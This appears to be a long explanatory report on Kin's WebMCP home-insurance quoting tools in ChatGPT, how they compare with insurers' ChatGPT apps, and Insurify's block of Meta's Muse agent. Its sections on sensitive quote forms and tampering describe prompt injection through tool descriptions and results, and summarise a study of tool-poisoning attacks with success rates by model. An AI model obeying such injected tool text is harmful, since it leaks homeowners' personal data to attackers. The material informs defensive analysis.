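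On 26 October, three days after Kin's announcement, the TAG published interim comments. It agreed that agents can be slow and unreliable without tools and saw value in WebMCP, but wanted its concerns addressed before the feature ships. It also suggested renaming the feature, perhaps to "Tools", because WebMCP has so little to do with MCP. The TAG had not reached consensus on how much each concern matters, and it postponed its final review to take account of Mozilla's new position and that week's W3C meetings in Dublin.

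## What happens when a homeowner asks ChatGPT for a Kin quote?

OpenAI added WebMCP support to ChatGPT on 25 August 2026, two months before Kin's announcement, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. OpenAI has documented how ChatGPT finds and calls a website's WebMCP tools, and Beinsure reported what Kin said about its own. These sources cover most of the steps between a homeowner's request and a price, but what happens inside Kin's system mostly has to be inferred.

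### Where site tools work

Site tools work only in the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, which runs on macOS and Windows. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, users open this browser from Work, the part of ChatGPT for complex tasks, or from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They don't have to install anything else and can turn site tools off in the browser's settings.

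Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT's Browser* reported at launch that the feature required GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra and did not work with GPT-5.6 Luna. It was also unavailable in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the versions of ChatGPT for large organizations and universities. The workspace restriction matters little to someone shopping for home insurance on a personal account.

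OpenAI has since begun rolling out newer models to Work and Codex, starting GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). The entries from 9 September to 26 October don't mention site tools, so they give no sign that OpenAI has extended the feature to Enterprise or Edu. The help page on site tools doesn't name any models and requires only that the user's account and selected model support the feature. The newer models may well support site tools, but neither document confirms it.

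Beinsure's "browser-based platform" for paying users sounds like the ChatGPT website, where site tools don't work. OpenAI is the better authority on its own product, and Beinsure may have meant the desktop app's built-in browser. The wording could also come from a mix-up with Work, which, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work*, is available on all plans on the desktop but only on paid plans on the web and on phones.

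A homeowner may therefore not need a paid ChatGPT plan to use Kin's tools. All plans, including the free one, may be able to open Work on the desktop, and OpenAI's help page on site tools doesn't list eligible plans. But a free account might still lack a suitable model. The easiest way to find out is to open a website that has tools and look for an arrow in the address bar.

Someone using ChatGPT on the web may still be able to get a Kin quote, because ChatGPT's cloud browser could fill in Kin's ordinary form, as Muse did. Getting a quote through ChatGPT therefore doesn't prove that ChatGPT used WebMCP.

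### From the request to the price

Suppose a homeowner in Texas opens Work in the desktop app and asks for a home insurance quote from Kin. ChatGPT can open Kin.com in a new tab, or the homeowner can go there first. ChatGPT then asks for permission to use the website, unless the homeowner has already allowed it or chosen a more permissive setting.

When the page has registered its tools, a gray arrow appears in the address bar. The homeowner can click it to see what each tool does and whether it only reads information or can also make changes. ChatGPT can choose a suitable tool on its own, and the arrow turns blue while it is using one. OpenAI documents this process for websites in general. Fahreddin Ozcan, a software engineer at Upstash, describes the same process on a programming documentation site, where ChatGPT can call a search tool instead of reading page after page.

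Getting a Kin quote probably takes more steps than a search, because it requires facts about a person and a house rather than just a phrase. Beinsure doesn't specify which of Kin's pages have tools. Each tool works only on the page that provides it, so if Kin put its quote tool only on the quote form, ChatGPT would have to click through to the form first. ChatGPT also doesn't support tools that come only from embedded content, so it couldn't use Kin's tools if a mortgage broker's website displayed the form in a frame.

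ChatGPT next needs answers to Kin's questions. It can take some from the conversation and ask the homeowner for the rest, though Kin's own property data should reduce the number of questions. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks the user to verify the request when a tool requests information from outside the open page. That should happen early in a home insurance quote, since a new customer's address and birth date aren't on Kin's page until someone supplies them.

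Before each call, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. OpenAI designed this review to catch unauthorized sharing and actions that don't match the request. ChatGPT also has to tell the homeowner what sensitive information it will send, where and why. It asks for confirmation immediately before sending, even if the homeowner approved the website or the whole task earlier.

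In this example, the confirmation might list the homeowner's name, address, birth date and a hail claim from 2023, with Kin as the recipient. If ChatGPT had wrongly guessed that the roof was new, the homeowner could also correct that before Kin calculated the price. But OpenAI describes the confirmation as a way to protect sensitive information, which may not include the roof's age. A careful homeowner would ask ChatGPT to list every answer before it calls the tool.

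The tool then passes the answers to Kin's existing quoting process, which presumably returns a premium as it would for anyone filling in the form. If Kin built several tools instead of one, ChatGPT would repeat the review for each call and might ask the user to confirm several times.

The homeowner can check the result in the conversation or on the web page. Checking both is worthwhile because the page may show a deductible that ChatGPT left out of its summary. The conversation also shows ChatGPT's tool calls in order, and the Sources list groups them by website.

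The homeowner now decides whether to buy. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before any purchase. The homeowner can also take over, read the policy documents and pay Kin directly because, as *Build Agent Ready Websites with ChatGPT* explains, the user and the agent work on the same live page.

ChatGPT can use the tools only while the page is open. If the homeowner closes the page and reopens it later, the quote will still be there only if Kin saved it. The built-in browser keeps its own cookies and logins, so a homeowner who later visits Kin.com in Chrome may have to sign in or find the quote again.

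### How ChatGPT finds Kin

WebMCP can help only after ChatGPT has opened Kin's page. If a homeowner just says, "Help me shop for home insurance," as Harper hopes people will, ChatGPT still has to choose which websites to visit. The software company Webfuse's summary of the March 2026 WebMCP draft lists the discovery of websites as "out of scope for now". Search Engine Journal points out that OpenAI hasn't stated any link between WebMCP and search rankings, citations or recommendations, though OpenAI hasn't ruled out a future one. For now, Kin has no documented reason to expect that adding tools will make ChatGPT recommend it more often.

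The tools could still help Kin indirectly. Suppose ChatGPT opens four insurers' websites, gets a price from Kin and gives up on two of the others because their forms are too difficult. Kin would then be one of two companies in the comparison. Nobody has published evidence that this happens with home insurance, but it is a more plausible benefit than a higher ranking.

A company can also partner directly with OpenAI. Visavadia (2026) reported in *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT* on 2 December that the British comparison website was partnering with OpenAI to bring its insurance comparisons to Dots. A dot works on its own cloud computer, while site tools need the desktop app's built-in browser, so on OpenAI's current description a dot could not call Kin's WebMCP tools and would have to use the ordinary form.

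### Why a quote form is a sensitive case

OpenAI warns that site tools can offer functions the visible page doesn't, which creates new risks. One is data exfiltration, where private information reaches someone who shouldn't have it. Another is prompt injection, where an AI agent wrongly treats text in a web page or a tool's result as an instruction.

A home insurance form collects much of what a thief would need to impersonate someone. It links a person's name, address and claims history to their birth date, which can't be replaced after a theft the way a bank card number can. Some carriers also ask for a Social Security number.

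The larger difficulty is that insurers have good reasons to ask for all this. If a shoe store's tool asked for a customer's birth date, ChatGPT should notice that the request didn't fit the task. But insurers normally ask for a birth date, and one could plausibly ask for a Social Security number too, because it may want to check the applicant's credit. ChatGPT's review of whether the information matches the request is therefore less likely to catch an excessive question on a quote form than on most other websites.

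An insurer might also collect too much information without bad intent. A programmer could copy every box from a long application into the tool's list of inputs, including details that the carrier needs only when someone buys a policy. A thorough AI agent might then use earlier conversations to fill in all the optional boxes, which a person might leave blank. The homeowner can refuse at the final confirmation if they read the list before approving it.

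This reliance on the user has long worried critics of browser agents. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the main defense against prompt injection seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, explained the company's defenses more fully the day after the launch. Site tools don't depend on the user alone, because they add an automatic review before each call, but a homeowner who sends an agent to fill in a form probably wants to stop paying attention to it.

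Prompt injection could enter through a tool's description, which ChatGPT reads before choosing the tool, or through the tool's result. A result might contain instructions to collect more information, or to call one policy the best without comparing it with others. Under OpenAI's rule, instructions from a website or tool can't authorize ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. The rule covers the homeowner's private data more clearly than the fairness of the comparison, since praising a policy isn't a sensitive action. Chrome for Developers also expects the companies that build agents to protect them from malicious text.

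A tool may also do things that its description leaves out. One described only as a price calculator might start an application, order a report on past claims or pass the homeowner's phone number to a sales team. ChatGPT shows whether a tool can make changes, but the website itself supplies the label that marks a tool as read-only. Search Engine Journal cautions that OpenAI's checks don't guarantee that a website or its responses are trustworthy. The checks make careless sharing less likely, but the homeowner still has to trust Kin with the information, just as if they had typed it in themselves.

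### What happens when someone tampers with the tools

A trustworthy company's page can still contain a dangerous tool. Many websites load code from other companies, such as advertising code, and an attacker who compromises that code can change the tools an agent sees. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) simulated such attacks on agents running GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had to search a knowledge base, send a sales report, check out from an online store and update a computer's graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool and sent it data from the task.

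| Type of manipulation | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tool replaces the real one during the session | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Fake tool is there from the start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Misleading text in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
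| Combination of methods | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

Attacks that replaced real tools with fake ones succeeded most often, but they usually stopped the agent from finishing its task. A homeowner would notice that no quote had arrived, but the attacker would already have the data. Misleading descriptions worked less often, but the agents still completed more than 80% of their tasks, so a homeowner might receive a correct quote and have no reason to suspect that anyone else had received their birth date.

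Claude ignored the attacker's tool in all 40 of its runs with the very long description, while Gemini sent data in 72% of its runs. The misleading description succeeded in 82% of runs when it appeared before the agent had any sensitive information, and in 28% when it appeared just before the agent's last step.

Lee and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that is especially relevant to WebMCP's labels. When they added a neutral extra tool, no agent misused it. When they falsely labelled the tool as read-only and changed nothing else, the attack succeeded in 87% of runs on average. The agents apparently took the label to mean that the tool was safe. The percentages depend heavily on the setup, though. A misleading description alone succeeded in 93% of runs in this experiment, compared with 59% in the main one.

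Lee and colleagues' results are good evidence that models can't reliably recognize a deceptive tool on their own, and therefore that additional checks matter. The results don't measure the risk of using ChatGPT on Kin's website, because the researchers used older models and their own test pages, and they didn't test OpenAI's site tools. Their setup also sent the data as soon as a model called the attacker's tool, whereas ChatGPT should review the call and ask the homeowner first.

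Those checks may miss an attacker's tool on Kin's page, because the tool would appear to belong to Kin. ChatGPT might ask the homeowner to approve sending their details to Kin.com, and the homeowner would have good reason to agree, even though the tool's code would send the details somewhere else. OpenAI doesn't explain whether its review can detect this.

Compromised code is dangerous even without WebMCP, since it may be able to copy whatever a person types into a form. An AI agent increases the risk because it may have access to more information than the form requires. If the homeowner had discussed their finances with ChatGPT earlier in the conversation, a deceptive tool could request those details too. Starting a new conversation for the quote would reduce what ChatGPT could reveal.

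Lee and colleagues recommend that WebMCP tie each tool to the source that created it, restrict the data that other companies' tools can receive, and log which tools a page registers and which ones the agent calls. ChatGPT's record of recently used tools is a partial version of such a log. A homeowner could use it to work out what had happened, but not to get the data back.

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tested four kinds of attack through deceptive tools on seven programs that connect AI models to MCP servers. Claude Desktop had strong safeguards, while the programming tool Cursor was highly susceptible. So a homeowner's risk on the same insurance website may depend on which AI agent they use.

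It is harder to estimate how often people would come across a deceptive tool. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan of 83 randomly chosen MCP servers that found deceptive tools in 5.5% of them. That is four or five servers, too few for a precise rate. The rate among websites that use WebMCP could also be quite different.

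## How does Kin's route differ from other insurers' ChatGPT apps?

Most insurers that offer prices in ChatGPT use a ChatGPT app, a service that people connect to and use inside a conversation. Waniwani, which builds these apps, counted 74 for insurance in September 2026, according to a press release in Insurance Edge's *Quotes Within Apps Like ChatGPT & Claude Are The Way Ahead* (2026). Kin put its tools on its own website instead. Both routes can return a quote from the insurer's pricing system, but they differ in who approves the connection, what the customer has to set up and which versions of ChatGPT support them.

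### How a ChatGPT app works

The insurer first sets up an MCP server with the tools that ChatGPT will call. It can also design a display that appears in the conversation, such as a card listing prices and coverage. OpenAI began accepting apps from other companies in December 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT app submissions* (2025). OpenAI now distributes them as plugins, packages that can contain apps, written instructions for ChatGPT or both. Insurers use "app" and "plugin" almost interchangeably.

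OpenAI reviews each app before adding it to the public directory. Its developer rules, in *Plugins*, require a company to verify its identity, publish a privacy policy and test its tools thoroughly. A tool can't have a promotional name such as "best", and its description can't encourage ChatGPT to choose it over a competitor's. The company also can't charge people extra for coming through ChatGPT.

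The privacy rules matter most for insurance. An app may collect only the information its task requires, and it may not ask for Social Security numbers. OpenAI also tells developers not to request precise locations, and gives addresses as an example. Carriers need to know where a house is to price it, yet OpenAI has approved home insurance apps, so the rule presumably applies to where the user is rather than to the house they want to insure.

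To use an app, a customer finds it in the plugin directory, installs it and connects it, signing in if the insurer requires an account. The customer can then call it by typing @ and its name, or let ChatGPT use it when it is relevant, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. When the comparison website Insurify launched its app, for example, users selected "Connect" in the directory and started a new conversation with "@Insurify", according to Agency Checklists (2026).

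The customer then answers questions in the chat instead of filling in a form. If a driver in Ohio asks the Liberty Mutual app for a car insurance quote, ChatGPT asks about the driver and the car. It puts the answers into the format the tool accepts and sends them to Liberty Mutual's server, which calculates a premium and returns it to the chat.

This keeps ChatGPT from inventing the price, but ChatGPT can still misunderstand an answer. Recamara (2026), in *Liberty Mutual becomes first major US carrier to offer insurance quotes*, warned that this could produce a quote that does not reflect the real risk. If the driver mentions "a small accident a few years ago", ChatGPT has to find out when it happened, because an accident two years ago may raise the premium while one six years ago would not. An ordinary form would have a box for the date. Kin's route has the same weakness whenever ChatGPT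 collects the answers in conversation.

Most insurers' apps send the customer to a website to buy the policy. OpenAI allows plugins to sell only physical goods and tells companies to complete purchases on their own sites. It has made some exceptions to these rules for finance. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes plugins that let adults with US accounts confirm each asset trade separately inside ChatGPT. OpenAI could later treat insurance purchases the same way.

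### The two routes compared

| | ChatGPT app | Kin's WebMCP tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | OpenAI, before the app enters the public directory | Kin decides what to offer, and OpenAI does not have to list it |
| Where it runs | On a server that the insurer or its supplier operates | In Kin's web page, while the page is open |
| What the user does first | Installs and connects the app | Opens the ChatGPT desktop app and allows ChatGPT to use Kin's website |
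| Where in ChatGPT it works | Web, desktop and phone, depending on the app | Only the desktop app's built-in browser |
| Who sees the data | OpenAI and the insurer | OpenAI and Kin |
| Which AI agents can use it | ChatGPT, and other assistants that the insurer connects to its server | Any AI agent whose browser supports WebMCP |
| Where the sale ends | Usually on the insurer's or marketplace's website | On Kin's website |

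Kin's route gives OpenAI less control. An insurer with an app has to accept OpenAI's terms and any later changes to them, which Recamara called a risk of depending on someone else's platform. An earlier version of Liberty Mutual's app appeared in ChatGPT and then disappeared, perhaps because the company was still testing it. Kin can change its tools without submitting them for review. Kin still depends on OpenAI to keep supporting site tools, but if OpenAI stopped, other AI agents could still use the page.

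Without a review, customers also lose some protection. The ban on Social Security numbers applies only to apps, so a WebMCP tool could ask for one, and it would be up to the homeowner to refuse.

Both routes share personal details with two companies, and an app can receive more than the user's latest answer. According to OpenAI's help page, an app may use relevant parts of the conversation and, if the user has ChatGPT's memory turned on, details from earlier conversations. The rules for developers forbid apps from collecting whole conversations. On personal plans, OpenAI may use information from apps to train its models unless the user turns off the setting that allows this.

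Beinsure describes not having to install a separate plug-in as an advantage of WebMCP. But people who use ChatGPT only on a phone can't use Kin's tools, while they can install another insurer's app if it supports phones.

### Do customers find the apps?

Waniwani argues that apps have a discovery problem because they mostly reach people who already know which insurer to ask for. It says ChatGPT used to suggest apps during conversations, but OpenAI paused this after users complained that the suggestions read like advertising. ChatGPT may be suggesting apps again, since OpenAI's current help page on plugins mentions reviewing "a plugin suggested during a conversation". Anthropic's Claude has suggested apps from its own directory since May 2026.

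With WebMCP, an AI agent that visits an insurer's website can use the tools it finds there, so there is no need to install anything for each insurer. Waniwani presents this as the solution, but it is only a partial one, because ChatGPT still has to choose the website and open it in its built-in browser.

Some evidence suggests that people find insurers through ChatGPT. Insurify reported that 5.7% of its new customers in the first half of 2026 discovered it through ChatGPT and other AI conversations, up from 0.15% a year earlier. The figure does not separate people who found the app from people who saw Insurify's name in an ordinary answer, so it is weak evidence that the app itself brings in customers.

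Waniwani's own figures have a similar problem. It reported early in the year that ChatGPT accounted for about 15% of digital insurers' website traffic, but Insurance Business' *OpenAI greenlights insurance quotes within ChatGPT* explains that this figure came from asking visitors. Tracking software attributed only 4% to ChatGPT. Some people may have read about an insurer in ChatGPT and typed its address later, which tracking would miss, while others may have misremembered how they found it. Both figures measure people's visits to websites, not quote requests from AI agents.

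An insurer can use both routes. Waniwani says that a company with an MCP server for an app can offer the same tools on its website by adding a script. Waniwani sells this technology and may understate the work involved, but the two routes use similar tools. The Spanish home insurer Tuio, a Waniwani customer, now has both.

### The main launches of 2026

Tuio's app, which offers home insurance in Spain, was the first ChatGPT app from an insurance provider. OpenAI approved it in early February, according to *OpenAI approves insurer-built AI app on ChatGPT* (Wells, 2026), published on February 9. According to Insurance Times, customers receive a personalized quote from a regulated carrier in real time without leaving ChatGPT. The article does not explain where they buy the policy. In late July, the large Spanish insurer Mapfre announced that it was taking a 38.9% stake in Tuio.

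Insurify launched its US app at almost the same time, but for car insurance and with estimates instead of quotes. The app took details such as the driver's age, vehicle, location and driving history, then showed estimated rates from several companies side by side. Insurance Journal's *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance* (2026) reported that customers went to Insurify's website to finalize the coverage and buy. Insurify's chief executive, Snejina Zacharia, spoke of "personalized quotes" in the same announcement, so shoppers could not tell from the word "quotes" alone what kind of price they would get.

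About six months later, Insurify upgraded the app to give real-time quotes in 11 states. Customers now buy on the chosen carrier's website or through Insurify's own agency. Insurify plans to reach more than 40 states by the end of 2026.

Liberty Mutual launched its app, also for car insurance, on 28 May in Arizona, Kentucky, Ohio, Missouri, New Mexico, Utah and Wisconsin. In its announcement, Liberty Mutual (2026) said its quotes come from the system it uses to set its own prices, while some comparison apps give price ranges. After getting a quote, the customer goes to LibertyMutual.com to choose the final coverage and bind the policy.

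Trade coverage has grouped Kin with Liberty Mutual because both can give prices through ChatGPT. Kin quotes home insurance through tools on a web page. Liberty Mutual also sells home insurance, but the app it launched in May quotes only car insurance and uses a server that customers connect to. A homeowner in Arizona or Missouri, where both companies' services should be available, could get a home quote from Kin and a car quote from Liberty Mutual but could not compare the two.

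Liberty Mutual also planned to reach more than 40 states by the end of the year, at least 34 more than the original seven. Insurance Journal mentioned the app in August and Waniwani in September, but neither gave a new number of states. Only the original seven can therefore be confirmed, and less than a month remains to meet the target.

Plymouth Rock's app is the closest US equivalent to Kin's tools, because it gives home insurance quotes from a single carrier. The company announced it at the start of August for all six states where it sells home insurance: Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Connecticut, New York and New Hampshire. Kin sells in none of them, so no homeowner can use both services to compare prices for the same house.

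A screenshot in Agency Checklists' *Plymouth Rock Unveils New Home Insurance Quoting Tool on ChatGPT* (2026) shows the tool offering one homeowner "Good", "Better" and "Best" coverage for $139, $175 and $218 a month, with a list of coverages beside the prices. The most expensive choice costs $948 a year more than the cheapest. The side-by-side comparison that Kin described in its own tests may also have been of this kind, with several versions of one carrier's policy.

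Plymouth Rock's customers can bind a policy without speaking to a licensed agent, according to *Plymouth Rock's ChatGPT quoting plugin puts the agent channel on notice* (Recamara, 2026). OpenAI's rules suggest that they bind it on Plymouth Rock's website. But independent agents can later buy policies that Plymouth Rock has sold directly, including those sold through ChatGPT, and take over serving the customers, the company told Agency Checklists. Kin's model has no such role for outside agents.

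On 2 December, Visavadia reported a partnership between MoneySuperMarket and OpenAI to bring comparisons to Dots. MoneySuperMarket already had a ChatGPT app for car insurance. It is unclear whether a dot will receive quotes or estimates, or where the customer will buy. If this works well, a dot could check prices before each renewal without the customer opening an app or a website. Neither Kin's tools nor an ordinary ChatGPT app does this by itself.

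Several other companies offer similar services:

- **Nsure**, a Florida-based marketplace, has a home insurance app that promises quotes from several carriers and sends customers to its website to buy. When Coverager tried it for Coverager's *Nsure launches ChatGPT app for home insurance quotes*, the app named participating carriers but returned no quotes.
- **Experian** compares estimated car insurance rates from more than 37 carriers, then sends customers to its own site, according to EMARKETER's *Insurance shopping moves inside ChatGPT*.
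- **Aviva** launched a home insurance app in April and added life insurance in June, according to Waniwani.
- **Ethos** gives estimates for term life insurance in the United States, also according to Waniwani.
- **MyChoice**, a Canadian comparison website, has an app for car and life insurance, according to MyChoice's announcement.

Coverager's failed test of Nsure's app is a reason for caution about Waniwani's count that 71 of the 74 insurance apps return "a real price". One failure doesn't prove that the app never works, but it shows that an app can be in the directory and still not give a shopper a quote. Deloitte's *Rethinking insurance distribution* describes much of this activity as "presence rather than performance" and considers it still too clunky to draw customers away from comparison websites. That description fits the early apps that gave only estimates better than it fits Plymouth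 Rock's, which should give a homeowner a price they can act on.

### Insurers that used WebMCP before Kin

On 9 September 2026, more than six weeks before Kin's announcement, Insurance Post reported that AI agents could now get real quotes directly from websites. The article, *AI leap allows insurer websites to quote directly to LLMs* (Hughes, 2026), stressed that customers no longer had to find or install an insurer's app.

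Hughes was almost certainly describing the companies in Waniwani's press release, which came out the same day and made the same point about apps. The release named three companies that had used WebMCP to put quoting tools on their websites: Tuio, which sells home insurance like Kin, the Swedish pet insurer Lassie and the French mortgage broker Pretto. Insurance Post also filed the article under Allianz and Aviva, but that is not evidence that either had adopted WebMCP, because Waniwani's release mentions them only for their ChatGPT apps.

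According to the release, an AI agent that reaches Tuio's website can request a personalized quote from Tuio's own pricing system without a person filling in a form. Kin later announced something very similar. Waniwani explained the idea with an example tool called "get_home_insurance_quote", which takes five inputs and may not match Tuio's own tool. Tuio and Lassie moved quickly, as OpenAI had added WebMCP support to ChatGPT only two weeks earlier.

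Tuio could also provide better evidence than Kin about which route works, because it sells home insurance through both an app and WebMCP tools, built by the same supplier. If it published how many people started a quote through each, how many finished and how many bought, other insurers could judge whether adding WebMCP to an existing app was worth the effort. The customers who chose each route might still differ, but the product and pricing would be the same.

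### Who was really first?

Almost every launch came with a claim to be first, and most of the claims are compatible because each is qualified differently. The claims about Insurify's and Tuio's apps come closest to conflicting. Waniwani's chief executive, Robin Diligent, said his company and Tuio had built "the first insurance app on ChatGPT", while Insurify claimed the first insurance app in OpenAI's directory.

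Insurify has the stronger claim to the first insurance app. Insurance Business' report on Tuio mentioned that OpenAI had approved Insurify's app the week before. Recamara's later account put Tuio first, but the earlier report is closer to the events and more specific about their order. Tuio can still claim the first app from an insurance provider, since Insurify is a marketplace. RegTech Analyst's *Waniwani raises $8m to power AI financial distribution* also describes Tuio's app as the first to give live quotes, which may be right because Insurify's app offered only estimates at the time.

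Liberty Mutual made a narrower claim, calling its app the first car insurance app of its kind from a carrier. Recamara called Liberty Mutual the first major US carrier to offer quotes inside ChatGPT. Neither description conflicts with Insurify's earlier launch, because Insurify sells other companies' policies.

Plymouth Rock's claim holds only if it is limited to US carriers. Bill Martin, who heads its home insurance business, went further and said, "We are the only home insurance carrier that can provide those answers." That was not true worldwide, because Tuio had offered home insurance quotes in ChatGPT since February and Aviva had launched its home insurance app in April.

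Companies outside the United States have also made qualified claims to be first. On 30 October, Ageas claimed to be the first UK motor insurer to offer a direct quote through ChatGPT, using its Esure brand (Simms, 2026, *Ageas claims UK motor insurer first on ChatGPT*). The words "insurer" and "direct" matter because British comparison websites already had car insurance apps. MyChoice claimed only to be first in Canada.

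Kin's claim to be the first US home insurer with WebMCP is consistent with all of these. Tuio used WebMCP earlier, but it sells its home insurance in Spain. Bringing the technology to US home insurance is a smaller achievement than inventing a new way to sell insurance.

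## Why did Insurify block an AI agent that Kin welcomed?

Insurify blocked Meta's Muse from its marketplace on 23 September 2026, when it already had its own ChatGPT app. Kin welcomed Muse a week later. Insurify said it was protecting shoppers from misleading prices. Misleading prices are a real danger, but a block does little to remove it. Insurify also had a commercial reason that Kin did not share.

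### Insurify's complaint

Insurify objected that Muse showed shoppers a price without the limits, deductibles, discounts, eligibility rules and disclosures. A spokesperson said a quote is "an offer of coverage, not just a price" (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta’s Personal AI Agent Muse*). Giorgos Zacharia, Insurify's co-founder and co-chief executive, criticized AI agents that extract "our carriers' rates" and put them in a stripped-down list.

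Insurify did not object to all AI shopping. It said it had no exclusive relationship with ChatGPT and its standard applied to "any agent, not just Muse". It offered to work with Meta on a version that met its requirements for privacy, security and informed choice.

The claim that Muse drops the terms rests on Insurify's word. Hemenway's article includes no reply from Meta and no example of a quote that Muse had shown without its terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta also did not respond to questions from three news organizations when Amazon blocked Muse three days earlier. At Muse's launch, Meta had said that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", which addresses a different worry. Insurify's claim is plausible, since an AI agent asked for the cheapest policy may well answer with just a price.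 But Muse can read ordinary web pages, so if a page shows the deductible, a user can ask Muse for it.

Insurify is the only insurance company known to have announced a block on Muse. Beinsure's *Neptune Insurance brings flood insurance shopping to AI agents* (2026) reported that Neptune, the largest private flood insurer in the United States, was opening to Muse and other AI agents by 2 October. Companies outside insurance were more divided. Mousicos's *Agentic AI* (2026) reported that Walmart encouraged AI agents to visit, while users ran into trouble at Delta, eBay, Yelp and Pizza Hut. It also cited data from the security company HUMAN that Muse made 72% of all daily requests from AI agents. If that share is typical, a website that blocked only Muse turned away most requests from AI agents.

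### What a list of prices hides

An invented example shows why the missing terms matter. Two carriers offer to insure the same Florida house for $400,000:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | $2,400 | $2,100 |
| Hurricane deductible | 2%, or $8,000 | 5%, or $20,000 |
| Owner's share of $14,000 in hurricane damage | $8,000 | $14,000 |
| Owner's share of $50,000 in hurricane damage | $8,000 | $20,000 |

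Policy B saves the owner $300 a year, but costs $12,000 more after any hurricane that does at least $20,000 of damage. If *p* is the chance of such a hurricane in a given year, the two policies cost the same on average when:

$12,000 × *p* = $300, so *p* = 1/40, or 2.5%

Policy B is worse on average if large losses happen more often than once in 40 years. If they happen once in 25 years, its higher deductible costs the owner an average of $480 a year, $180 more than the policy saves. If they happen once in 100 years, the deductible costs an average of $120 a year, and the owner comes out $180 ahead. Smaller hurricanes also make Policy B less attractive, because the owner pays more under it whenever damage exceeds $8,000.

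The risk of a single large loss matters as well as the average. An owner with a 2.5% chance of a large loss each year has about a 53% chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage. Someone who could not come up with $20,000 after a storm might sensibly pay the extra $300 even where large losses are much rarer.

Insurify is right about the danger, because a list that shows only premiums makes Policy B look like the obvious choice. But AI agents did not create this problem. The Zebra, another marketplace, says its own quotes are "always sorted by price", which would also put Policy B first. A marketplace can reduce the problem by showing the deductible next to the premium or, better, by asking every carrier to quote for the same deductible, so that shoppers can compare the prices fairly.

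Insurify's own ChatGPT app also gave only estimates at first. A later upgrade lets drivers compare coverage details and payment schedules too, so the app was closer to the company's own standard in September than in February.

Blocking Muse also doesn't stop homeowners from getting a bare list of prices, because they can send the agent to five carriers' websites instead. Each carrier may assume a different dwelling limit and deductible, which could make that list more misleading than one from Insurify.

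### Can a website make an AI agent show the terms?

A WebMCP quote tool can return the deductibles and main exclusions with the premium, so a website can make sure the AI agent receives these terms. But the agent doesn't have to pass them on to the user. The tool's result could include a request to show the deductible, but a well-protected agent should be wary of instructions from websites.

A ChatGPT app gives the insurer more control, because the insurer can show "$20,000 hurricane deductible" beside "$2,100 a year" in its own display, however ChatGPT words its summary. This is the best argument for treating Insurify's app differently from Muse. With Kin's WebMCP tools, the nearest equivalent to that display is Kin's own web page.

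Another solution is an agreement between the website and the company that makes the AI agent. Meta could promise to show the main deductibles with every price, and Insurify could send test shoppers to check. Insurify and The Zebra attached conditions when they later opened to personal AI agents, according to PYMNTS. Those conditions help shoppers only if they cover what the agent displays, not just how it uses the website.

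### Who gains from the comparison?

A marketplace makes money from people coming to its site to compare policies. It can earn a commission when a shopper buys, and it can sell insurers access to its visitors. MediaAlpha, an advertising company that extended its partnership with Insurify in 2024, described Insurify as a way for insurers to market to insurance shoppers. The Zebra, another marketplace, also carries insurers' ads, though it says they never affect how it ranks quotes.

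If Muse collects the prices and shows them in its own chat, the shopper may never see those ads and may buy directly from the cheapest carrier. Insurify would have obtained the quotes while Meta kept the customer's attention, so Insurify had good reason to object even if Muse had displayed every deductible correctly.

Kin earns money when someone buys a Kin policy, wherever that person compared policies, including through an AI agent. Other carriers see the same advantage. Root, a car insurer, supplies live quotes to The Zebra and lets shoppers move to Root's own website to buy. The announcement in Coverager's *Root integrates with The Zebra* describes this as meeting shoppers "wherever those decisions happen".

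Carriers take a risk too. Sacra's *Agent Accessibility Turns Carriers Into Infrastructure* argues that the carrier whose website is easiest for software to use can win business but lose its relationship with the customer. The argument draws on an interview with the head of Asteroid, who has a commercial interest in the subject because the company sells browser automation. But it fits Kin, which makes more from customers who renew and add car insurance. An AI agent that brings a homeowner to Kin this year could take them to a competitor at the next renewal.

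A list that showed only prices would also hurt some carriers. The company selling Policy A would lose customers to Policy B even in places where A was the better deal. Carriers with low deductibles therefore have a commercial reason to want the terms shown and to allow AI agents on their sites.

Amazon's position resembles Insurify's. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose software shops on Amazon for users, and Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon also has its own AI shopping tools.

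These incentives don't fully determine what a company does. Walmart also profits when people browse its store, yet it encouraged AI agents. On 9 October, Insurify (2026) announced that it was joining Sierra, which builds AI agents for businesses, and other technology companies to work on AI insurance shopping. It opened its marketplace to personal agents within about ten weeks of blocking Muse, probably because a marketplace can lose even more by keeping agents out. If people start their comparisons in Muse or ChatGPT, a marketplace that those agents can't use may not get the customer at all.

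### May a website refuse a customer's AI agent?

A US website can generally try to keep AI agents out, and Amazon's case against Perplexity has not changed that. It is less clear what the website's owner can legally do when an agent gets in anyway.

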